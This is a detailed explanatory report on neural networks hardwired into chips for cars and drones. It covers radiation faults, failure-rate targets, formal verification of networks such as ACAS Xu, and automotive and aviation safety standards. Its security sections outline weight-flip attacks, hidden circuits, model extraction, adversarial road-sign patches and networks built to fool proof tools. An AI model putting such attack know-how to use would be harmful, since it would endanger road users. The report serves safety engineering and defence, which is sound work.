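Earlier proton tests, from 2022, covered Google's Edge TPU and the chip in Intel's device. Jonckers and colleagues cite these tests as evidence that both chips suit only short missions in low Earth orbit, where radiation is far stronger than on the ground.

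### What hardwiring changes

Hardwiring rules out both weight errors in the small example. In a compute-in-ROM chip, a particle could still disturb the wire carrying a weight during a read, but the next read would give the correct value.

An ordinary FPGA with constant weights lacks this advantage because the memory that defines its circuits is rewritable. In the FPGA design that Memon and colleagues tested, the design software marked 13.2 million of 30.9 million configuration bits as essential. If one of these bits flips, the circuit can change and stay changed until the FPGA reloads its configuration.

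Hardwiring might not have prevented all of the Intel device's lasting failures. Kučerák and colleagues could not tell whether the pulses had corrupted weights, instructions or settings. A hardwired chip also has settings and counters that can go wrong, although a reset would restore them without reloading a model.

Activations, running sums, adapters and control circuits remain exposed. Faults can also affect the logic. RADNEXT's *From MOSFETs to FinFETs* covers alpha-particle tests of logic circuits and latches as well as memory. Pruning weights to save chip area could make the remaining faults more harmful. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) cites a simulation in which pruned networks were more sensitive to faults because they had less redundancy.

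Permanent defects are harder to work around on a hardwired chip. Tedeschi and colleagues describe designs with loadable weights that shift work from broken multipliers to spare ones. A hardwired chip can't do this if each weight has its own circuit, but the damage may be smaller, because a broken circuit then affects only one weight instead of the thousands of multiplications that a shared multiplier performs.

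Large chips are also more likely to have a manufacturing defect. Li assumes that 75% of 520-square-millimetre chips would work, or 55 to 60% on a cautious estimate. A manufacturer might want to sell chips with one wrong weight if they still classified test pictures well. Each of those chips would run a slightly different network, so tests of the intended network would not fully apply to it.

Ageing can cause similar problems years later. Transistors gradually slow down, so a result may reach the next circuit too late, especially at high temperatures. Reloading the weights would not fix this on either kind of chip.

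### Failure rates and the target for cars

Engineers measure failure rates in FIT, the number of failures expected in a billion hours of operation. Nvidia converts beam results into FIT using the flux at New York City, where about 13 neutrons pass through each square centimetre every hour. In simplified form:

flips per billion hours = flips in the beam ÷ neutrons per cm² in the beam × 13 × 1 billion

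Nijsink and colleagues counted 492 flips after 118 billion neutrons per square centimetre:

492 ÷ 118 billion × 13 × 1 billion = 54 flips per billion hours

Their weight memory has 262,144 bits. At the same rate per bit, larger memories would have these flip rates:

| Contents of the memory | Bits | Flips per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| All MobileNetV2 weights, at 8 bits each | 27.2 million | 5,600 |
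| Outputs of one early MobileNetV2 layer, at 8 bits each | 9.6 million | 2,000 |
| Rewritable last layer in *HaShiFlex*, at 32 bits per weight | 41 million | 8,500 |
| The 1,280 features before that layer, at 8 bits each | 10,240 | 2 |
| Rank-16 adapter for one large Llama layer, at 6 bits per weight | 0.8 million | 160 |

ISO 26262 grades the safety requirements for car functions from A to D, with D the strictest. According to Texas Instruments (2020), hardware for grade D should cause at most 10 dangerous failures per billion hours. Infineon expresses the same limit as less than 10⁻⁸ per hour. At that rate, a million cars each driven an hour a day would have three or four dangerous failures a year.

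Grade D also requires at least 99% of the failure rate to come from faults that can't cause danger on their own, either because they are harmless or because a safety mechanism handles them. At most 10% of that share may come from faults that stay hidden until a second fault makes them dangerous.

Bits in MobileNetV2's weight memory would flip at a rate of 5,600 FIT, which is 560 times the target of 10 FIT for dangerous failures. Most flips are harmless, but if one in 100 made the car miss an obstacle, the rate of dangerous failures would still be 56 FIT. The target also covers the whole function, including the camera and the electronics that control the brakes, so only part of the 10 FIT is available for the neural network chip.

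Hardwiring the weights eliminates their 5,600 bit flips, but 2,000 remain in the activations if the chip stores a whole early layer. *HaShiFlex* avoids this activation memory, but its rewritable last layer would have more flips than all of MobileNetV2's weights stored at eight bits each. Storing that layer at eight bits per weight instead of 32 would reduce its flip rate to about 2,100. Any rewritable part of a hardwired network therefore needs as much protection as an ordinary weight memory.

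Actual rates depend on the manufacturing process and can rise or fall from one process to the next. Narasimham, Montoya and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Trends and Bias Dependence of SRAM SER* that memory's susceptibility per bit rose between the 7- and 5-nanometre processes, then fell between 5 and 3 nanometres. The example also leaves out alpha particles and slow neutrons, which AMD's *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements* lists separately.

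Permanent faults count towards the same target. Texas Instruments (2021) estimates 19.3 FIT before safety mechanisms for the TCAN1167-Q1, a small chip that connects electronics to a car's internal wiring. Permanent faults in the chip and its package contribute 18.1 FIT and soft errors 1.2. Allowing for harmless and detected faults leaves 3.7 FIT, more than a third of the grade D limit. Soft errors would make up a larger share of the faults in a neural network chip with megabytes of memory, but hardwiring the weights would not prevent faults in its package or solder joints.

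### Error-correcting codes, self-tests and duplicate chips

An error-correcting code stores check bits with each word of memory. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two, and it needs eight check bits for a 64-bit word. If one particle strike in 100 caused an error the code couldn't correct, and one in 100 of those errors were dangerous, the rate of dangerous errors in MobileNetV2's weights would fall to about 0.6 FIT.

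The code works less well when one strike flips several neighbouring bits. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, simulated strikes, a third of which flipped more than one bit, and measured how long networks could run before needing fresh weights. The usual code extended this time by 62% when the network's error was allowed to rise by 5%, but by only 7% when it was allowed to rise by 50%. Their own method, which estimates damaged weights from intact ones, roughly doubled the time in both cases. Designers can also place the bits of each word far apart, so that a single strike flips only one bit in each word it damages.

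These codes protect stored numbers but don't detect faults in multipliers or counters. The design by Tedeschi and colleagues therefore splits its arithmetic circuits into two halves that do the same calculation a few clock cycles apart. If the results differ, the chip goes back and repeats the step. Three copies of the controller vote on what to do next. Together with error-correcting codes, these measures reduced the share of faults that caused wrong results to between 0.20% and 0.25%. The protected chip is 15% larger and loses about half its speed when it runs everything twice.

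A hardwired chip can't split its circuits this way, because each half contains different weights. But it may be fast enough to process every picture twice. The fully fixed version of *HaShiFlex* could handle four million pictures a second, so repeating 30 of them would use more energy but cause almost no delay. This would expose most soft errors but miss permanent defects, which produce the same wrong answer both times.

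To find permanent defects, the chip can process a test picture and compare its output with the known correct one. On a hardwired chip, the correct output never changes, so the designers can build it into the circuit too. The comparison should include all the output numbers, because a fault can change them without changing the winning category. Running a test after every ten camera pictures would expose an error like the repeated "bird" within about a third of a second, during which a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 10 metres. One test picture won't reveal every defective weight, so the car would also need a larger set of tests at start-up.

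A car can run two identical chips at the same time and compare their answers. A disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which chip is at fault. A third chip allows a majority vote, at three times the cost of a single chip.

Running the same network on extra chips doesn't protect against mistakes in the model, because every copy makes the same ones. If two different networks each missed one pedestrian in 10,000 and their mistakes were independent, they would both miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. In practice their mistakes would overlap, since a person in dark clothes on an unlit road is hard for both to detect. A second sensor, such as lidar, is likely to add more protection than a second network that uses the same camera.

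### Changing and copying a model

Deliberate changes to stored weights can do far more damage than random bit flips. *The Weight of a Bit* cites a simulated attack in which about 13 chosen flips reduced a network's accuracy to nearly zero. Das and colleagues warn that scaling factors are another weak point. These numbers convert a quantised network's small integers back to their proper range, so one wrong factor can distort many values at once.

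Attackers cannot rewrite hardwired weights and scaling factors. They could rewrite adapters and other rewritable layers, so a chip that has these must accept updates only from the manufacturer. Das and colleagues describe another possible attack, in which someone adds a hidden circuit during design or manufacture and triggers it later. If the circuit were part of the masks, every chip made from them would contain it.

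Copying a model doesn't change how any car behaves, but it lets an attacker search unnoticed for inputs that fool the model. Weights stored in ordinary memory can be easy to copy. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) recovered all the weights of three networks from the shared memory of an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, using only administrator access. Naskar proposes keeping the weights encrypted until they enter the accelerator and estimates that this would take 1.6% of the memory bandwidth. A chip with loadable weights could therefore have much of the secrecy of one with built-in weights and still accept updates.

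In *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, Li estimates that hardwiring a model raises the cost of copying it from $2,000 to more than $50,000. Both figures are doubtful. Li also writes that copying a model from a graphics processor takes less than an hour with free software, so $2,000 seems high. For a 28-nanometre hardwired chip, Li expects copying to take three to six months using a laboratory that costs $5,000 to $10,000 a day, but $50,000 would pay for only five to ten days.

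An attacker might also infer the weights from small changes in the chip's power use. Li acknowledges that this could be cheaper, because fixed weights produce the same pattern each time, and that countermeasures would add 10 to 20% to the chip's area and power. Keeping the weights secret doesn't help if the model is already public. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Taalas's HC1, although not necessarily the exact three-bit and six-bit weights that the chip uses.

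### Altered signs and patches

An attacker can also mislead a car without touching the chip, by changing what its camera sees. A sticker on a stop sign might look like graffiti to a driver but make the network read the sign as a speed limit. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* that an altered image can fool a network even when its weights are perfectly protected.

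An altered sign has to fool the network from different distances and angles and in changing light, so it is harder to design than a single altered picture. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second captures about 120 pictures of a sign as the car approaches it from 60 metres away at 15 metres a second. The control system can compare the network's answers across those pictures and check them against a map. However, a patch that fools the network from most angles would still pass the comparison, and temporary signs are often missing from maps.

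Fixed weights give an attacker more time, because a patch that fools one hardwired chip will keep fooling every chip with the same weights until the carmaker replaces the chips or adds an outside check. New weights might defeat the patch, but they are not a reliable defence, because Oesch and colleagues note that altered images often fool other networks trained for the same task.

### One flaw in every car

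A flaw in the weights affects every car in the fleet, whereas soft errors occur in individual cars at different times. Suppose a city introduces a new kind of roadworks barrier that the network mistakes for open road. If one car in 1,000 encounters such a barrier each day, a fleet of a million cars would make the same mistake up to 1,000 times on the first day.

Cars with loadable weights share flaws too, but the carmaker can correct them with an update. An attacker who broke into the update system could install harmful weights in every car, which is impossible with a fully hardwired fleet.

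Oesch and colleagues propose giving devices in the same fleet different models, so that an attack developed on one would be less likely to work on the others. They leave open how well this would protect a fleet in which each device runs only one model. Chips with loadable weights could receive the different models as files, but hardwired chips would need separate masks for each version. Four extra versions would cost $200,000 for a small drone network, at the $50,000 each assumed earlier, and about $177 million for the 120-billion-weight model, at $44.3 million each. The manufacturer would also have to test every version separately. A pedestrian who is hard for every version to detect would still be in danger from every car.

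## Mathematical proofs about a fixed network

Any flaw in hardwired weights reaches every car in the fleet, so a manufacturer has good reason to look for flaws before ordering masks. A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated range, whereas tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. The proof requires the exact weights, the range of inputs and a property that the outputs must have, such as staying below a limit. If the property is false, a proof tool may find a counterexample, which is an input in the range that gives an unacceptable output.

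### Proving a limit with interval bounds

Take a network that helps keep a car in its lane. Its input x is the car's distance from the middle of the lane in decimetres, from −3 (left) to 3 (right). Two neurons replace negative sums with zero, and the output y is the strength of the steering correction:

- first neuron: a = max(0, 2x)
- second neuron: b = max(0, −2x)
- output: y = a + b

At x = 3 the neurons give 6 and 0, and at x = −3 they give 0 and 6, so the output never exceeds 6. A proof tool doesn't know this in advance. The simplest method, interval bounds, passes the whole range through the network instead of a single number:

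- x lies between −3 and 3
- 2x and −2x each lie between −6 and 6
- a and b each lie between 0 and 6
- y lies between 0 and 12

If the steering can safely take a correction of up to 15, these four lines prove that the network stays within the limit for every x, including fractions. If the limit is 8, the network still stays within it, but the bound of 12 is too loose to prove this. The bound is loose because the method adds the highest value of a to the highest value of b, although the car can't be to the left and to the right of the middle at once.

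Splitting the range solves the problem here. When x is between 0 and 3, b is zero, and when x is between −3 and 0, a is zero. In both cases y is at most 6, which proves that it stays within the limit of 8. Larger networks can require splitting the range into a huge number of pieces.

Other tools split the proof into cases, according to whether each neuron passes its sum on or outputs zero. Once a tool has assumed one or the other for every neuron, the network becomes a linear formula. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, so a useful tool has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

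### The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises when to turn. Its developers had calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that the table took up more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft electronics. The developers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, and these took up less than three megabytes in total.

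Each network takes five inputs: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which network to use. *UR4NNV* (2024) lists five possible previous advisories and nine times from 0 to 100 seconds, giving the 45 combinations. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights. It scores five options, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The options are clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn, and a strong left or right turn.

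Engineers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests can't rule out a failure on an untested input. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote a proof tool called Reluplex. It first looks for a counterexample while allowing violations of the rule that a neuron outputs zero when its input sum is negative, then repairs these violations one by one. If repeated repairs to a neuron fail, it considers the negative and non-negative cases separately. The table lists the results.

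| Situation | Required output | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, reported false for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two versions) | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
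| Nearby intruder approaching from the left | Strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| Nearby intruder, previous advice "weak right" | Strong left turn | 1 | Proved |
| Intruder far away (two versions) | "Clear of conflict" | 1 for each version | Proved for both |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False |

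The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable because the property was stricter than the system needed. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn advisory they can give "clear of conflict" a poor score even when the intruder is far away.

The failure in the last row was a real error, because the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining. In a hardwired network, that fix would have required new masks.

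*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) reports that rounding led the proof tool, Reluplex, to false counterexamples on two of the networks. Later competition results suggest that only one of the two counterexamples was false, which would reduce the 35 failures to 34. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) also gives 34.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* estimates how many inputs make a network fail, because one counterexample doesn't show how common a failure is. For one network, it counts at least 23,547 failing inputs when each input has three decimal places.

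None of these properties guarantees that two aircraft will miss each other, because that depends on a sequence of advisories. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the networks together with the aircraft's movements and found an encounter that ends in a collision. The aircraft start 18.6 kilometres apart and 75 seconds from reaching the same height. The collision looks avoidable, but the system keeps advising a right turn in the final seconds.

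### How far the methods reach in 2026

Proof tools have become much faster. Reluplex took 2.7 hours on average for each of its 41 proofs about the "clear of conflict" threshold. The 2018 tool ReluVal, which uses intervals and splitting much like the lane example, cut the time for one of the other checks from 61 hours to 47 seconds.

The latest results come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition applies the first four ACAS Xu properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for 186 checks. Three tools settled all of them, proving the property in 139 checks and finding a counterexample in 47. One of them, PyRAT, took one to three seconds per network to check the threshold property and proved it for the four networks on which Reluplex had given no answer.

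The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main part of the competition. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some tasks related to cars and drones.

| Network | Property | Checks | Proved | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified YOLO object detector, 52 × 52 pixel pictures | Still finds the object after small pixel changes | 72 | 66 | 0 |
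| VGG-16 photo classifier, 138 million weights | Keeps the right category after small pixel changes | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Indoor object classifiers | Keep the right category after a tiny camera movement | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with weights of −1 and +1 | Keep the right category after small pixel changes | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Drone controller with a network that imitates the drone's motion | Flight stays stable | 80 | 68 | 12 |

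The VGG-16 result shows that what a tool can prove depends on the size of the permitted change as well as the number of weights. In the indoor test, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree, which is far less than a camera shakes on a moving car.

The results for the traffic-sign networks should concern chip designers. Weights of −1 and +1 are ideal for small fixed circuits, and two of the three networks classify more than 95% of German signs correctly. But no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them. The tests changed each pixel by at most 1 to 15 brightness levels.

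Engineers can train a network so that its answers are easier to prove stable, but this makes it less accurate. The networks in Ladner and colleagues' paper include classifiers of small photographs trained this way. One that had to tolerate changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255 was right on 83.5% of pictures, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer stable for 66.0%. With the same design and changes of 8 levels, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

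A manufacturer also has to decide which tool to trust. In the main part of the competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, α,β-CROWN gave one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. A carmaker should ask for such a proof before ordering masks, or at least verify the network with two unrelated tools.

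### When the computer rounds differently from the proof

Most proofs treat weights and signals as ideal real numbers. But graphics processors usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

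Such differences can invalidate a proof. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how to construct pictures that change a network's answer even though a proof tool has ruled this out. Its experiments used networks trained to resist small changes to handwritten digits and photographs.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the computer's additions and change their behavior accordingly. Every proof tool they tested was vulnerable. The result shows that a proof about a model file may not hold on the processor that runs it. Because these networks were designed to deceive, it doesn't show how often a network trained without that aim would fail.

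In 50 checks on adaptive cruise control at the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 + 17 = 51, at least one check must have received both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers penalised none of the three tools. They accept a counterexample that misses the output limit by up to 0.0001, but don't let it overrule another tool's proof, so this was probably a borderline case.

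### Proofs about integer arithmetic

A hardwired chip that calculates with integers avoids this problem. The order in which integers are added doesn't change the result, as long as the register is wide enough to hold the sum. Adding 1,280 products of 8-bit numbers gives at most about 21 million, and a 32-bit register can hold about 2.1 billion.

However, this advantage comes from using integers and depends little on fixing the weights. The GAP8 chip on the Crazyflie also runs networks with 8-bit weights, which it loads from memory. Hardwiring adds the assurance that the chip will keep using the same weights as the proof. A chip with loadable weights can provide nearly the same assurance by comparing a checksum of its weights with the expected value at start-up and during use.

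A proof is still hard to find when the network uses integers. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that verifying quantised networks with a fixed number format is NP-complete, as it is for networks with exact fractions. This means a counterexample is quick to check by running the network once, but every known method for finding one or ruling it out can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size.

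The earlier paper *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) shows that the problem is PSPACE-hard, which is thought to be harder than NP-complete, if the required property can refer to individual bits. Alsmann and colleagues explain that many readers wrongly blamed quantisation for this. The PSPACE-hard version takes as input a network with exact weights and a separately chosen number format. A hardwired chip's weights are already in its own format, so the NP-complete result applies even to properties about individual bits.

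Rounding also complicates the proofs. After each layer, a quantised chip usually scales its sums back to a few bits, so its outputs change in steps instead of continuously. Tools that use interval bounds can handle this exactly by rounding both ends of each interval, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. Tools that use linear formulas have to allow for an error of up to half a step in every neuron, which loosens their bounds.

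If a network has very few inputs, engineers could skip the proof and test every combination of input values. Five 8-bit inputs have about 1.1 trillion combinations. A pipelined chip that accepts 100 million combinations a second could test them all in three hours. With five 16-bit inputs, the same chip would need about 380 million years.

### Checking the circuit against the trained model

A proof about a model applies to a chip only if the chip computes that model. Engineers can check this in stages, starting by comparing the trained network with its integer version. Rounding changes the weights, so the two can't match exactly. Engineers therefore compare their accuracy on test data or try to prove a limit on how far their outputs differ. Katz and colleagues used two copies of a network side by side for a similar proof, but their method worked only for small networks. The competition's new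 file format can describe properties of several networks at once, which should make such comparisons easier to set up.

The integer model and the circuit must match bit for bit. An equivalence checker, a standard tool in chip design, feeds the same inputs to both and adds a comparison that outputs 1 if any bit differs. It then tries to prove that the comparison can never output 1.

The neuron from the beginning shows why testing a few inputs is not enough. Its circuit multiplies by 0.375 by adding a quarter of the input to an eighth of it. Suppose the model drops fractions after the addition, while the circuit drops them before it:

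| Input | Model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 4 | 1.5, rounded down to 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 2 | 0.75, rounded down to 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 7 | 2.625, rounded down to 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The three inputs used earlier all pass, and only the 7 exposes the error. An 8-bit input has 256 possible values, so a computer can try all of them on every multiplier. MobileNetV2's 3.4 million weights would require about 870 million trials, a small job for a modern computer. The checker still has to check the adders and the wiring between layers.

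Further checks compare the circuit description with the finished layout, which is how Pai found the short circuit between neighbouring weights. Factory tests then check each chip for manufacturing defects. Even with these checks, a proof about the network assumes working circuits and doesn't cover the random faults described in the previous section.

A hardwired chip has no driver or on-board compiler that could alter the calculation after these checks. It still depends on the compiler that turned the model into a circuit, but that compiler runs once, before manufacture, and engineers can check its output. For a loadable-weight chip, engineers verify the general circuit once and then check the compiler's output for every new model.

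### Worst-case timing

A correct answer that arrives too late can still cause a crash. In a fixed pipeline, the delay is the number of clock cycles divided by the clock frequency. If every picture takes 2,000 cycles at 200 million cycles a second, the answer always arrives after 10 microseconds. Chip design tools check that a signal can travel the slowest path between two registers within one clock cycle, even at the highest permitted temperature and the lowest supply voltage.

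On a general-purpose processor, the delay also depends on interrupts, other programs and whether the data are already in fast memory. Engineers can measure the longest delay in a million runs, but the next run might take longer.

Some of this uncertainty remains even when the weights are hardwired. If the chip keeps camera pictures or activations in a memory that other processors also use, it may have to wait for access. Suppose it makes 10,000 reads per picture, one after another, and each normally takes 0.1 microseconds but can take 1 microsecond when the memory is busy. The reads then take between 1 and 10 milliseconds in total. To guarantee that the chip meets a deadline, the designer has to reserve a share of the memory's time for the network or give it a memory of its own.

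Timing can also vary with the network and its input. A language model takes longer as its cache grows, and a chip that skips zeros or waits for spikes takes longer on busy scenes. A chip with loadable weights can take a fixed number of cycles if it keeps those weights on the chip and follows a fixed schedule. Predictable timing therefore depends more on how the chip organises its work than on whether its weights can change.

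### Analogue circuits

Proofs about analogue chips are harder because the resistances that represent the weights vary from one chip to the next and change with temperature and age.

Interval bounds can include this variation. If each of the four weights in the lane example can be off by up to 10%, each neuron outputs at most 2.2 × 3 = 6.6. With the output weights at 1.1, the bound without splitting rises from 12 to 14.52, within the limit of 15. With splitting, it rises from 6 to 7.26, within the limit of 8. If the weights can be off by 20%, the correction can reach 2.4 × 3 × 1.2 = 8.64, which exceeds the limit of 8.

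Ladner and colleagues list one competing tool, NNV, that can prove properties for a range of weights. Such a proof covers only weights within that range, so the manufacturer would need evidence that every chip's weights stay within it for the life of the vehicle.

### No formula defines a pedestrian

ACAS Xu suits mathematical proofs because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. An engineer can define "intruder directly ahead" by setting a few limits on these numbers. A color camera image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and nobody can write a formula for which combinations show a pedestrian, which is why the car uses a network to detect them.

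Researchers therefore prove more limited properties, most commonly that small changes to a particular picture don't change the network's answer. Such a proof can rule out some failures caused by camera noise, but it covers only slight variations of pictures that someone has already labelled. It can't show that the network would recognise a different pedestrian in a different street.

Another substitute is a second network that generates pictures. In one set of competition checks, it generates the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. One input sets the distance to that vehicle, and four others vary the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the tools must prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. The best tools proved this in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12.

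This gives the property a physical meaning, because the input is now a distance in front of the car. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover a trailer lying on its side if the generator never produces one.

Proofs are more useful for the parts of a vehicle that work with measured quantities. The control network in the Delft racing drone has roughly 10,000 weights, about as many as one ACAS Xu network, and its inputs are position, speed and rotation. Engineers could try to prove that it always levels the drone after a steep turn, then build the same weights into a chip. But the proof would hold only if the position estimate were correct, and the network that won the main event crashed twice, both times starting with a corrupted position estimate.

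## Safety standards and the checks that software used to provide

Before a new car model goes on sale in Europe, an approval authority must accept the manufacturer's evidence that it is safe. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and the regulator can demand a recall later. Proofs and fault tests are only part of the evidence, and engineers use standards to decide what else they need. Most of these standards are older than the neural networks now in cars and drones. The table shows the status of the main documents in early December 2026.

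| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in car electronics and software | In use, latest edition 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Car functions that are inadequate even without a fault | In use since 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | In use since December 2024, one step below a full standard |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Cybersecurity and software updates | In force since 2021 |
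| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving | Due to take effect at the end of January 2027 |
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | In use since 2011 |
| DO-254 | Aircraft electronics | In use since 2000 |
| EASA Concept Paper on AI | Machine learning in aviation | Issue 02 from 2024, Issue 03 in draft |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposal |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Machine learning in aircraft equipment | Draft, no sign of publication |

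EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. ED-324 and ARP6983 are two names for one document, which the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing together.

### Standards for cars

Engineers set the ISO 26262 grade for a dangerous failure by rating how badly it could injure someone (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where it matters (up to 4) and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm (up to 3). A total of 7 gives grade A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. For example, a car braking hard in traffic for no reason scores 9, a grade C, because someone could die (3), most journeys involve traffic (4) and most drivers behind could still react in time (2). For a hardwired chip, an assessor would ask for the calculated failure rate, tests of the safety mechanisms and records of the design process.

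None of this shows whether the network recognises a cyclist at dusk, which is a question for ISO 21448. Under that standard, engineers look for conditions that trigger wrong behaviour, such as low sun, and then improve the function or restrict where it works. They also have to estimate how many of these conditions they have not yet found. Once a hardwired chip is in the car, restricting where the function works may be the only option.

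ISO/PAS 8800 applies both standards to AI and adds requirements for data. The carmaker has to show where the training and test pictures came from, how accurate their labels are and whether they cover the operating conditions. Five kinds of light, six kinds of weather and eight kinds of road user make 240 combinations. At 500 labelled examples each, the carmaker would need 120,000, and some combinations, such as a horse rider in fog, would be hard to find.

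In 2025, Britain and Germany proposed a UN group on AI in cars because approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how companies develop the AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The group's April 2026 reading list includes all three ISO documents and UL 4600, an American standard for safety arguments about autonomous products. The group's guidance is unfinished, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives June 2027 as the new deadline.

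### UN rules and the EU AI Act

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks, including risks from suppliers. Regulation 156 requires them to control software updates and track software versions. Both would still apply to a car with a hardwired network, because the rest of the car contains a lot of software. For the network itself, a cybersecurity assessor would ask less about malicious updates and more about hidden circuits and altered road signs.

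In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for systems that do all the driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that such a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, monitoring after sale and a data recorder. One version of the rules, Regulation 185, relies on official approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

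These rules depend more on a safety case and on monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Monitoring helps only if the manufacturer can act on the results, which is harder when the network is hardwired.

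The European Union approves fully automated vehicles under its own rules, but normally allows only 1,500 registrations a year for each type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited registrations possible for automated valet parking at up to 30 kilometres an hour. The car must detect a small test object in places such as a ramp, a parking space and the far side of a curve. Valet parking suits a hardwired network better than a robotaxi service does, because the manufacturer can define the operating conditions narrowly and a slow car can stop almost anywhere.

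The EU's AI Act affects cars and drones mainly through later rules. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to AI in products covered by certain product safety laws. These products include motor vehicles and unmanned aircraft, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). However, when the European Commission writes new rules for AI safety components in these products, it must take into account the Act's main requirements, including those on training data, logging and human oversight.

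The EU AI Act would still cover a network built into hardware. It defines an AI system as "machine-based", and its data requirements apply to models trained with data, whether they run as software or as a circuit. A pedestrian detector for emergency braking counts as a safety component, unlike a voice control that only changes the music.

### Standards for aircraft and drones

DO-178C requires developers to trace aircraft software back to written requirements and test it against them. The rules are stricter for software whose failure would be more dangerous. A trained network doesn't fit this method well, because none of its weights corresponds to a requirement such as "detect power lines". SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* analyses why developers can't rely on the existing standards for AI.

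DO-254 applies a similar process to custom chips and FPGAs. It requires less evidence for a simple device, meaning one that tests and analysis can fully verify. A network with five 8-bit inputs might qualify, since a chip could run through every combination of inputs in hours. A network that takes camera images could not qualify because it has too many possible inputs to test them all.

EASA wrote its guidance specifically for machine learning. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper applies to any group of hardware or software parts that includes a trained model. It covers AI that assists a person or works with one, so it does not fully cover a drone that makes its own decisions. EASA (2026) took comments on a proposed Issue 03 until 12 August. A separate proposal, NPA 2025-07, would turn the AI Act's requirements into aviation specifications. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial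 Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply those specifications to each area of aviation.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives June 2026 as the target for publishing the joint standard, but a web search did not find the published version, so it is either late or came out with little notice. EUROCAE's work list gives a target of June 2027 for another document, on reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. That document would matter for control networks like the one in the Delft racing drone, which learned to fly this way.

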